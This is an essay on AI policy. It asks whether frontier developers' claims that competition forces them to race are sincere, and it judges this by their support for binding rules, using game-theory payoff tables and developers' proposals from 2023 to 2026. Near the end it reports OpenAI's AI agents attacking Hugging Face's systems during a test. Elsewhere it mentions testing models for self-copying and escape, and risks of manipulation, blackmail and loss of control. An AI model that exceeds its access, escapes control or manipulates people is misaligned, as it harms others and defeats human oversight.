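# Support for binding rules on all AI developers as a test of whether race arguments are sincere

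## What is the race argument, and what would a rule for everyone change?

A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable general AI models. Several of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could do catastrophic harm and that its development is moving too fast. Most of them have kept developing it at speed anyway, citing competition. The race argument is the claim that a company or country must keep developing AI at speed because, if it stopped, its rivals would carry on and stopping would only change who leads.

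Outsiders cannot directly observe why a company or government races to develop AI, so they cannot easily check its claim that it is racing only because its rivals are. If the claim is true, the actor should support enforceable rules that bind them all, because such rules take away its reason for racing. The sincerity test is whether it supports such rules, which outsiders can check.

### Rival companies and rival states

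Anthropic used the argument about rival companies in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published safety commitments. Semafor reported that the pledge had committed the company to halt training if a model reached a certain threshold, unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that the company did not really feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

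Anthropic argued at more length in the new policy that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others went on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic was therefore claiming that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, as well as cost that developer money.

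Some people make the same argument about rival countries instead of rival companies. On 8 September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported the remark and his view that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

Developers often use both versions together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that describes, in a single sentence, each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Developers in 2026 use "pacing" to mean deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government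 to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that slowing down would need. As Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* pointed out, they did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Their request is a modest step towards a common rule, since a person can want the tools to exist and still oppose every law that would use them.

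### What the argument rules out

The race argument has three premises: it would be better if every developer slowed down, the others will not slow down if one developer does so alone, and letting the others pull ahead is worse than everyone continuing at the present speed. It follows that a developer should not slow down alone, but this conclusion does not extend to slowing down together. A rule that holds rivals back would make the second premise false. The belief that everyone should slow down would remain, and it is a reason to support the rule.

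The race argument therefore applies only to unilateral restraint, meaning slowing or stopping alone with no assurance that rivals will do the same. Kaplan objected to "unilateral" commitments. Bessent's stated reason would no longer apply if China agreed to pause and could show that it had. Freese (2026), in *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, goes further and argues that "somebody else will do it" is close to the textbook reason for having collective rules, because governments regulate industries where competition puts responsible companies at a disadvantage.

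Shop hours are an everyday example of the race argument. Two bakers on the same street would both like Sundays off, but if only one closes, he loses customers to the other, perhaps for good. So both open every Sunday, and they end up tired, having sold about as much bread over the week as they would have in six days. A by-law that closes all bakeries on Sundays gives both the day off, and neither loses customers to the other. Each baker was right to refuse to close alone, but that was never a reason to oppose the by-law. If one of them has spent years explaining that he opens only because of the competition, and then campaigns against the by-law, his neighbours may start to wonder whether he wants the Sunday income.

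An AI developer might have reasons other than rivalry to keep building. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that he wants AI development to slow down, and wants legislation to that end, but considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He gave several reasons why a halt is undesirable: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first is a race argument. A rule that bound every country would address it but not the others. The sincerity test therefore applies to an actor only to the extent that the actor cites rivalry as a reason.

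Some people make an argument that resembles the race argument, but they want to win. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the position that a state, typically the United States, should speed up its own work to reach artificial general intelligence (AI at least as able as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking) before anyone else. On this position, the state should avoid rules that slow its own development and try to slow its competitors'. The position often rests on what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine, the belief that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all the others. Someone who believes this and expects to come first has a reason to race even if every rival offers to stop. That person may well prefer to say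 they are forced to race, because a company or country that has no choice gets more sympathy than one that wants to win. The sincerity test is a tool for distinguishing those who want to win from those who are forced to race.

Not everyone accepts that rivals would keep racing if one side slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, put Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones. It estimated that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow so closely, for instance by training on the outputs of American models and copying proven methods. If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China too. The analysis concludes that the United States might be able to regulate on its own without losing its lead, though it lists caveats and the estimates are rough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum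 also dispute the premise. They argue that racing may be warranted if the opponent is certain to race, but that such certainty is implausible and a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does. The sincerity test does not depend on who is right, because it concerns what a racing actor ought to want given its own view of its rivals.

### What makes a rule binding on everyone

Unlike a pledge, a binding rule has legal force and carries a penalty for breach. Anthropic wrote its own promise to pause and was able to drop it. The White House accord of 29 September 2026, in which leading AI companies undertook to police themselves, is also voluntary. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public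 at risk.

AI companies do not sign a contract with each other to slow down, partly because competition law forbids many agreements between competitors to hold back their products. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally challenging, partly for this reason, and would need government support.

A multilateral rule binds all the relevant competitors, whether they are firms under one law or states under one treaty. The by-law on Sunday closing is multilateral for the two bakers, but it does not bind a supermarket in the next town, so it does not help them if the supermarket was the competitor they were worried about.

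Licensing is a strict kind of binding rule. A developer needs a public authority's permission before it trains or releases certain models, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a new medicine. A government could instead let developers go ahead by default and keep the power to stop them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) describes Amodei's proposals of November 2026 as including such a power, with independent testing and government authority to block models deemed unsafe. The two systems can have much the same effect in practice, but if the government doesn't act, a developer can go ahead only under the second.

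Verification is how the parties to a rule check that the others are keeping it. This is easy for the bakers, since anyone can see whether the lights are on, but a company can train a model in a data centre without its competitors knowing much about it. In the September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts with the kind of access that employees have, and compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Verification matters to the race argument because a rule that some rivals can secretly break may end up binding only the honest ones, leaving them in the same position as if they had slowed down alone.

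The best-known model for rules between states is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. The IAEA can refer a country to the UN Security Council, but it has no police of its own. A similar international agency for AI would have the power to inspect and audit AI projects to verify compliance. Governments would still have to agree on the limits and on what happens to a country that exceeds them.

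### Who the actors are, and where rules can come from

Seven companies recur in the debate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI all train frontier models and compete directly for customers and staff. Microsoft trains its own models and is a large investor in OpenAI. Nvidia is mainly a supplier, designing much of the hardware the others use for training. It earns money from the race whoever is ahead, so it can't easily argue that a faster rival forces it to sell more chips. When a company in that position argues against restraint, it usually has China in mind as the rival.

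A US state legislature can in practice reach all the big American developers, since they all do business in the large states, but it has little power over a company in China. A federal law covers the whole country. It can set a floor and leave states free to be stricter, which InfoCom reports is what Amodei asked for, or it can displace state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption. The choice matters a lot for judging a company's motives. A strong federal rule with preemption binds everyone equally, but a weak one can leave developers less bound than they were before, and a company that lobbied for it can still truthfully say it supported federal regulation.

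Washington had done little to regulate AI developers by the end of 2026. Axios notes that the Trump administration has largely resisted binding AI rules, and InfoCom reports that Trump has cited the danger of China catching up as a reason for lighter ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from the start of December, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's September essay.

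The European Union has gone further. When Amodei published that essay, Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what he was asking for had become law in Europe in August 2025. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put their models on the European market, wherever they have their headquarters, so it binds American and Chinese developers that sell there. China also regulates its own companies. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an opinion piece in Eco-Business, describes China's framework for AI risks as extensive, though these rules may or may not slow Chinese developers down.

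No international treaty limits the pace of frontier AI development. In September 2026, the United States and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful but would not restrain anyone.

These levels matter because each answers a different version of the race argument. A company that says it cannot slow down because of other American developers has no ground, on that reasoning, for opposing a federal law that slows all of them. A company that says it cannot slow down because of China can consistently oppose the federal law, but it should be keen on a verified agreement between Washington and Beijing. Speakers do not always stay with one version. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of OpenAI, which argued that particular American rules, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, would damage the country's prospects against China. The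 rival in that argument is China, not the other American companies, which the rules would also have bound. A company might name its competitors when critics ask it to stop alone, China when Congress drafts a bill, and the impossibility of inspections when somebody proposes a treaty. All of these claims could be true at once, or the company could be using whichever is convenient. The way to tell is to see whether it will actually work for any rule at any level.

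The test should be whether a developer works for binding rules, not whether it praises them. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and a critic of the industry, wrote in September 2026 that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying their lobbyists to do the opposite. Public statements in favour of regulation are easy to make, while lobbying for a specific bill may help it become law. Lobbying is still imperfect evidence, because a developer may oppose a bill that is bad, or support one that happens to hurt its smaller competitors. The question is how much a developer's response to a rule that would also bind its rivals can tell us about whether it was sincere in blaming them for the race.

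## Why should a developer that feels forced to race want rules that bind its rivals?

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. The pause would be meant to give regulation and society time to catch up. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the journalist Robert Wright's account of the exchange.

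Chang's question removes rivals as a reason to race, so the answer depends only on the developer's own preferences. A developer that races only because others do should say yes, as Hassabis did, while one that would race anyway should say no, if it is honest. A proposed binding rule makes the question more than hypothetical, because the rule would hold rivals back whether or not they were willing.

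### From the race argument to support for a rule

The sincerity test adds three claims to the premises of the race argument: that the developer has no other reason to race, that an enforceable rule would slow its rivals as well, and that a developer will generally support a rule that gets it something it wants if doing so has few drawbacks. If the premises and these claims are all true, the developer will support the rule.

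A developer that says it is forced to race claims that it wants everyone to slow down and that it carries on only because of its rivals. If both claims are true, it should support a rule that slows every developer. A sincere developer could still oppose the rule because it expects its rivals to break it or objects to something else in the same bill. If neither reason explains its opposition, at least one of the claims is false, and the race argument was not the whole of its reasoning.

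Game theory makes this more exact. Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and each must choose between restraint and racing. The numbers in the table are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that developer.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets −2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

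A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −2 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The race argument is correct here that A would only hurt itself by stopping alone.

In this table A is a forced racer: it ranks "both restrain" above "both race". A willing racer ranks them the other way.

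| Outcome | Value to a forced racer | Value to a willing racer |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 5 | 5 |
| Both restrain themselves | 3 | 1 |
| Both race | 1 | 3 |
| It restrains itself alone | −2 | −2 |

Without a binding rule, a developer that feels forced to race and one that wants to race behave identically, because racing is the better choice for each whatever its rival does. Both can truthfully say that stopping alone would be a mistake.

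An enforceable rule on both developers removes the outcomes in which only one of them races. The choice is then between both holding back under the rule and both racing without it. The forced racer gains 2 points from the rule and the willing racer loses 2, so for the first time they have reason to act differently.

The rule has to bind the developer that supports it. A rule that held back only B would give A its best outcome, 5 points, whichever kind of racer A was, so A's support would not show which kind it was. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company can want such actions whether or not it feels forced to race.

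### Hockey helmets and bank robbers

The reasoning is much older than the AI industry. When ice hockey players were free to choose, they skated without helmets, yet in secret ballots they almost always favoured a rule requiring them (Taipei Times, 2005). *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with a *Newsweek* story about Teddy Green, a player who had suffered a terrible head injury. One player told the magazine that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't because the others didn't. "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them," he said.

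The secret ballot tested whether the players were sincere. If they went bareheaded only because their opponents did, they should have voted for the helmet rule, and they did. If they had voted against it, we would have concluded that they liked playing without helmets, perhaps out of vanity, which was the explanation the star Bobby Hull gave in the same story. AI developers take their positions in public, where supporting rules can earn them goodwill, so their record is weaker evidence than a secret ballot.

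Schelling also mentions Don Awrey, a player who told *Newsweek* after seeing Green's injury that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anyone said. Schelling remarked that television viewers in Boston knew he did not. Awrey may well have meant it at the time, but his promise was an act of unilateral restraint, like the pledge that Anthropic dropped in 2026, and he had the same reasons as everyone else to abandon it.

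Some good outcomes, like everyone driving on the same side of the road, need little enforcement once everyone expects them. In other cases, such as the prisoner's dilemma, Schelling wrote that the better outcome requires coercion, an enforceable contract or some other way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's. If A and B only promise each other restraint, each can still get 5 instead of 3 by breaking its promise while the other keeps its own. A developer that feels forced to race therefore has a reason to want enforcement as well as an agreement. A developer that says competition compels it to race, but supports only voluntary commitments, is backing something that by its own account should not work.

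The biologist Garrett Hardin had made the general case five years earlier in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which gives its remedy under the heading "Mutual Coercion Mutually Agreed Upon". One of his examples is a factory owner who sees no reason not to muddy the stream that runs past his door. Another is a bank robber, whom society stops by forbidding robbery, not by appealing to his sense of responsibility. The coercion is acceptable because it is mutual, and each person accepts a limit on himself in exchange for the same limit on everybody else. That exchange benefits a developer that races only because its rivals do, but merely restricts one that would race anyway.

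Schelling thought that a rule could also change how people judge the choice. Players might think a man cowardly for choosing to wear a helmet, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Something similar probably holds for companies, where a chief executive who slows down voluntarily has more to explain to investors than one who is obeying a law. If so, the rule is worth more to a forced racer than the 2 points in the table.

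A developer's support for a binding rule doesn't make the rule good for the rest of us. In a footnote, Schelling pointed out that racketeers enforcing a code of silence and conspirators organising a monopoly face the same dilemma, and would also like a way to bind each other. Support for a common rule is evidence that a developer prefers joint restraint to a race, but it might prefer restraint because the rule would keep out new competitors.

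### How well do rivals have to keep the rule?

Real rules leak. Suppose that A will keep the rule and that B will keep it with probability *q*. With the payoffs in the first table, A gets 3 if B complies and −2 if B secretly races, so A can expect

3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 2.

Without the rule, both developers race and A gets 1. With the rule, A's expected payoff is 5*q* − 2, where *q* is the probability that its rival complies. A should support the rule if this payoff is greater than 1, which means *q* must be greater than 0.6. So a developer that is forced to race and has these payoffs should accept the rule even if it expects its rival to break it a third of the time.

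In general, write *R* for the value of joint restraint, *P* for the value of a race that both join, and *S* for the value of restraining oneself alone. A forced racer should support the rule when

*q* > (*P* − *S*) / (*R* − *S*).

The formula leaves out the value of racing alone, because a developer that keeps the rule never gets it. It also assumes that the rival would certainly race without a rule. If the rival might hold back anyway, the rule adds less and *q* has to be higher.

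The probability of compliance that A needs before accepting a rule depends heavily on how bad it would be to fall behind a cheating rival. If restraining alone is worth −10 instead of −2, A needs a probability of about 0.85, and at −20 it needs about 0.91. So a government that regards a rival's lead as a disaster can sincerely turn down a rule that a less worried government would accept. A more dangerous race lowers the probability A needs. If A thinks a race that both join is worth −1 instead of 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the other payoffs keep their original values, it should accept a rule with only a one-in-five chance of compliance. Developers that warn of catastrophe should therefore be fairly tolerant of rules that rivals might break, unless they think falling behind would be nearly as bad or worse.

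Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use other payoffs. To represent the views of people who favour racing, they give joint restraint 3, a race that both join 2, restraining alone 0 and racing alone 4, which puts the threshold at two thirds. They then argue that a race is more dangerous than its advocates admit and its prize smaller, so they lower the joint race to 1 and racing alone to 3, and the threshold falls to one third. They warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order, so these thresholds are only illustrations. But the change in order matters, because on the revised figures a country gains nothing by racing alone against a rival that holds back. Confidence that the rival will hold back might therefore largely replace the penalty needed in the prisoner's dilemma.

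The penalty needed to keep A honest can be worked out from the first table, where A gains 2 points by cheating if B complies and 3 points if B cheats too. The penalty A expects is its size multiplied by the chance that inspectors catch the breach. If this is above 3 points, A does best to comply whatever B does. If it is between 2 and 3 points, A should comply only if it trusts B to. If it is below 2 points, A does best to cheat whatever B does, just as it would under a pledge.

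A forced racer can therefore have good reason to oppose a particular rule if it expects too much cheating, but it still has reason to want a better one. In the first table, each rise of 0.1 in the probability that B complies is worth half a point to A, so A should ask for inspections and heavier penalties. A willing racer has no such interest, and is more likely to point out that some developers would cheat and to suggest no fix.

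### More than two competitors

The AI race involves more than two developers, and a rule will rarely bind them all. For situations like this, Schelling defined *k* as the smallest number of participants who must hold back for them to be better off than if nobody did. When that many do, the participants who stay out gain even more.

How close *k* comes to the whole group depends on the problem. Schelling compared whaling with paying for a lighthouse. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, restraint isn't worthwhile for the other captains, however many of them there are. Shipowners who share the cost of a lighthouse only need enough contributors to make each share affordable, and how many others use the light without paying matters little.

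AI seems to have features of both cases. If the fear is that some developer will cause a terrible accident, each one that slows down may reduce the danger, so a rule that binds most of them is worth having. If the fear is being overtaken, a single fast developer outside the rule could defeat its purpose. ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese developers depend on following American ones therefore matters a great deal. If it is right, American companies could be enough to reach *k* on their own.

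Schelling's number also gives a standard for judging complaints about free riders. A forced racer may resent a competitor that escapes the rule and profits from everyone else's restraint, but it has sufficient reason to reject the rule only if it thinks the rule would leave it worse off than a full race would. A developer that turns down a gain because someone else would gain more cares about its rank, and has moved some way towards wanting to win.

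### Who has applied this to AI companies

Some writers on internet forums about AI safety make a version of this inference. They would judge a company by whether it pushes the government towards regulation or away from it, not by whether it stops alone. Protesters have sometimes framed their demands in a similar way. Michaël Trazzi, on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices, called on the company's management, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race, in a statement posted as *hunger strike 2 this time in front of deepmind*. Lobbying for a law that slowed every company would be one way to do that without DeepMind having to stop alone.

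Legal writers pay more attention to institutions in making this argument, though they disagree about how far to believe the companies. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, takes Anthropic at its word. He writes that the company abandoned its safety commitments because the competitive structure "left it no choice", not because it wanted to.

Thomas proposes copying FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law requires these firms to join, and FINRA's more than 3,000 members compete fiercely under the same rules. AI companies already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Thomas says includes every major frontier developer except xAI, but no law makes a company join it or obey it. He wants Congress to require membership and a government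 agency to have the final say over the rules. That is close to Hardin's formula, with the companies helping to write the rules that coerce them. If Thomas is right about why Anthropic changed its policy, Anthropic should welcome such a body.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), both law professors, are more suspicious. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, they argue that a national policy of racing damages safety either by putting real pressure on developers or by giving "a convenient alibi to labs that deprioritize safety". They do not say which companies are under pressure and which are using the alibi.

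Abiri (2025) goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, arguing that the case for giving up regulation in order to win survives because it serves powerful interests, including companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. He quotes the submissions that OpenAI and Google made to the US government in March 2025. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition that policy decisions would decide. The argument is clearly useful to both companies. Responsible Statecraft reports the technology investor Marc Andreessen's account of Washington policymakers who at first supported AI regulation and later came to think that American technology companies need to succeed. But people can believe an argument that suits them, and Abiri's evidence of motive does not settle whether OpenAI or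 Google believes this one. To find out, we need a case where the argument and the interest conflict, such as a rule that binds all rivals. The race argument favours such a rule, while a company's wish to avoid oversight does not.

### People who do not claim to be forced

Plenty of people who favour fast AI development have never said they would stop if others did. Some say they must win because a rival's victory would be terrible. Whether the sincerity test applies to them depends on what they would think of an outcome in which neither side wins. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's concern that if America paused to focus on safety, it could find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Vance's fear is about pausing alone. It replaces the −2 with a much lower number, and so raises the level of compliance he should demand, but it gives him no reason to prefer a race to a pause that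 China verifiably joined.

Other officials want more than parity. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan set global dominance as its goal. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026. A treaty that held both countries to the same pace would prevent either from achieving dominance through speed, so someone with that goal can oppose the treaty without inconsistency.

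A racer with ordinary values may also think this way if it is confident of winning. Suppose that when both rivals race, the winner gets the 5 points for racing alone and the loser gets −2. With an even chance of winning, the race is worth 1.5 on average, close to the 1 in the first table and well short of the 3 for joint restraint. But if a racer thinks its chance of winning is above 5/7, or about 71%, it will value the race at more than 3 and prefer it to any common rule. Two rivals cannot both have chances that good, which is one reason to ask confident racers to show their calculations.

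The strongest argument for racing is that AI systems may soon speed up AI research, so that a small lead quickly becomes overwhelming. Arbel and Tokson doubt that any lead would last. They note that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched the new approach of OpenAI's o1 model about four months after its release in September 2024, and they expect hardware and electricity to limit systems that improve themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres, and that self-improving AI would make it more likely that nobody, including the winner, stays in control. It is uncertain how much weight these replies deserve, because nobody has yet seen how far a self-improving system would go. The case for racing is much stronger if a small lead can become permanent.

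People who expect to win because they are the better side also need to explain how racing would affect everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a country's own interest from the moral claim that its victory would be better for the world, which needs more support. Rendall and colleagues point out that if humans lost control of AI, countries that never joined the race would suffer too.

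Another group thinks that restraint would sacrifice too much, no matter who else joins in. Advanced AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and every year of delay would postpone that. Research on making AI safe may also depend on having more capable systems to study, so a pause could delay safety work too. If these losses take 3 points off the value of joint restraint, it falls to 0, below the value of the race. This argument is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on what rivals do. It is weaker against many proposed rules, which would have far smaller downsides than a pause. Bores, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, compares his New York bill with the state's cybersecurity rules for finance, which made firms write down what responsible ones were already doing, without driving Wall Street out of the city. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make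 America Lose The Race With China* also argues that safety rules would affect the American lead too little to matter. But a rule with almost no downsides won't slow anyone down much either, so a developer's support for one is only weak evidence that it would accept a real slowdown.

People who think AI is not very dangerous see nothing to gain from joint restraint. They don't need the race argument, because they would continue at full speed even without rivals, but some of them use it anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* says that many people "want to have it both ways", treating AI as just another technology when somebody raises its dangers and as a race that America must win when somebody proposes a delay. If AI is like electricity or the car, a country that comes second can copy the leader and catch up.

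None of these people fail the sincerity test by opposing a common rule, because anyone who believed their stated reasons would oppose it too. A willing racer still has to defend its chances of winning and its right to take the risk, and someone who thinks restraint would sacrifice too much has to defend that estimate. Neither can claim, as a forced racer does, that it would stop if the others did. A developer that has publicly said it would stop if the others did is in a different position. Hassabis's brief, hedged answer to a hypothetical question does not commit Google to any particular bill. But as long as he stands by it, he cannot reject a well-enforced pause for everyone on the ground that Google needs to win.

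## What binding rules have AI developers asked for?

Hassabis was answering a journalist's hypothetical question. Other leaders of AI companies have asked governments for rules unprompted, some in pages of detail. These requests can be compared by whom the rule would bind, who would enforce it, when it would start, and what the speaker gave up by asking for it at the time. A forced racer should want a rule that also binds itself, has a real enforcer, and starts soon, while a willing racer can happily support one that starts when some future machine exists.

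### Licences in 2023

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, what rules he would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. The agency would have had the same power over OpenAI as over its American competitors. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He said an effective system would need a global element, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, though he admitted this sounded naive.

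He didn't say how capable a model would have to be before it needed a licence, which determines whether the proposal would have slowed anyone down. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post that Altman wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, gave a partial answer. They thought that superintelligence, by which they meant AI dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence, would probably need something like an IAEA eventually. The authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. It would leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries.

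The three founders also suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a joint project for the companies to join, or everyone could make an agreement, backed by a new organisation, to limit how much frontier capability grew each year. The yearly limit closely resembles what developers began to call pacing three years later. It would also work well for a developer that races only because its rivals do, since it removes the fear that a rival will pull ahead and lets everyone keep working.

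But the scheme in the post would not have required a licence for any product that OpenAI or its competitors sold at the time. OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits, and it considered the systems of 2023 far below that threshold. The founders thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They suggested that companies start by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and that individual countries follow.

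OpenAI was therefore asking for a strict rule with no start date, which cost it nothing in the meantime. That is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. If the danger comes from future systems, licensing the chatbots of 2023 would have been mostly a waste of everyone's time. But a willing racer could have signed the post as comfortably as a forced one, so it is weak evidence about which kind OpenAI was. (The founders also gave a reason not to stop altogether, which was that stopping would take something like global surveillance.)

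In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the same Senate subcommittee that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including some run by outsiders, and he compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes. By his own account, the company then settled for less. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei recalled concluding that the right approach in 2023 and 2024 was transparency, meaning that developers should have to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. He reasoned that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might impose pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. That is a reasonable argument, but a duty to publish documents doesn't slow developers down very much, so we can learn little from Anthropic's requests in those years about whether it would have accepted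 a real limit on its speed.

### A different tone in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked him how harmful it would be for America to require prior government approval, as Cruz said Europe did. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light federal framework.

A requirement to get approval in advance is a form of licensing, so Altman was rejecting the kind of rule that he had recommended to other senators two years earlier. On a charitable reading, his positions were consistent, because he had only ever wanted licences for models above a very high threshold, such as superintelligence, and Cruz was asking about AI in general.

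By this hearing, the rival that worried senators was China, which an American licensing agency could not bind. That could justify dropping the proposed agency, but it strengthened the case for the international authority Altman had described in 2023. OpenAI returned to that idea in May 2026, when Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, proposed an international body modelled on the IAEA.

### Anthropic's two requests of June 2026

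Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with little or no human help. The paper drew attention for saying it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily ...", which SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 4 June.

Anthropic's call for an option to slow AI development binds nobody until someone can exercise that option. Scientific American asked the company how it would work and got no answer. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine and that Elon Musk would never slow down in any case. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical technology blog Tech Trenches, objected that Anthropic had promised to slow down only if every rival did the same, so it would never have to keep its pledge.

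The condition is not suspicious in itself, since a developer that races only because its rivals do would attach it. But a developer that wants to race can attach it too, confident that some rival will refuse. The offer is informative only if the developer also works to bring its rivals in, and the natural way to do that is to ask for a law.

Amodei did ask for binding regulation that month, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to go beyond transparency. His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. His proposal would require a qualified third party to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release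 if the tests showed an unacceptable danger. A public agency or private firms under government inspection could do the testing, and the law would need safeguards against officials who used the power to reward friends or punish enemies.

This was a much more serious request than those of 2023. It named an enforcer, it would have applied to Anthropic's own products, and Amodei wanted it immediately. Anthropic also promised substantial money to back the proposal. But the blocking power covered only deployment. If a model failed the tests, the company could still use it internally to develop a better one, and much of the race takes place inside the companies.

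The *Pacing the Frontier* letter followed in July, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. It asks only for the tools to slow down, so it binds nobody and sets no date. Endorsing it required almost no sacrifice from the two companies, but it put on record that they wanted the means to slow down together.

### What changed in September 2026

In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI said in August that it had slowed the training of some of its most advanced models to improve security. On 6 September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post called *An Alien Mind*. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* reported that he believed no lab had solved the problems of aligning and monitoring AI well enough "to continue responsibly scaling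 at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards that each must meet before going further.

According to Gândul's *Avertisment fără precedent din partea șefului cercetării OpenAI*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC, Pachocki called for laws or international agreements to set bars that developers would have to meet. He suggested that independent auditors or government agencies could check compliance. Under his proposal, a developer that fell short could not scale up further or release advanced models. The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’* quotes him as saying that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", although he thought that broader interventions were necessary.

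He therefore thinks a company should slow down alone for a while, and that governments should then make everyone do it. OpenAI had already slowed some of its training. This is slightly less clear as evidence of sincerity, because a company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's servers has reasons to slow down besides the general good. Gândul also reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, agreed with the warnings but said they risked looking like self-interested hype unless OpenAI gave its concrete reasons for concern.

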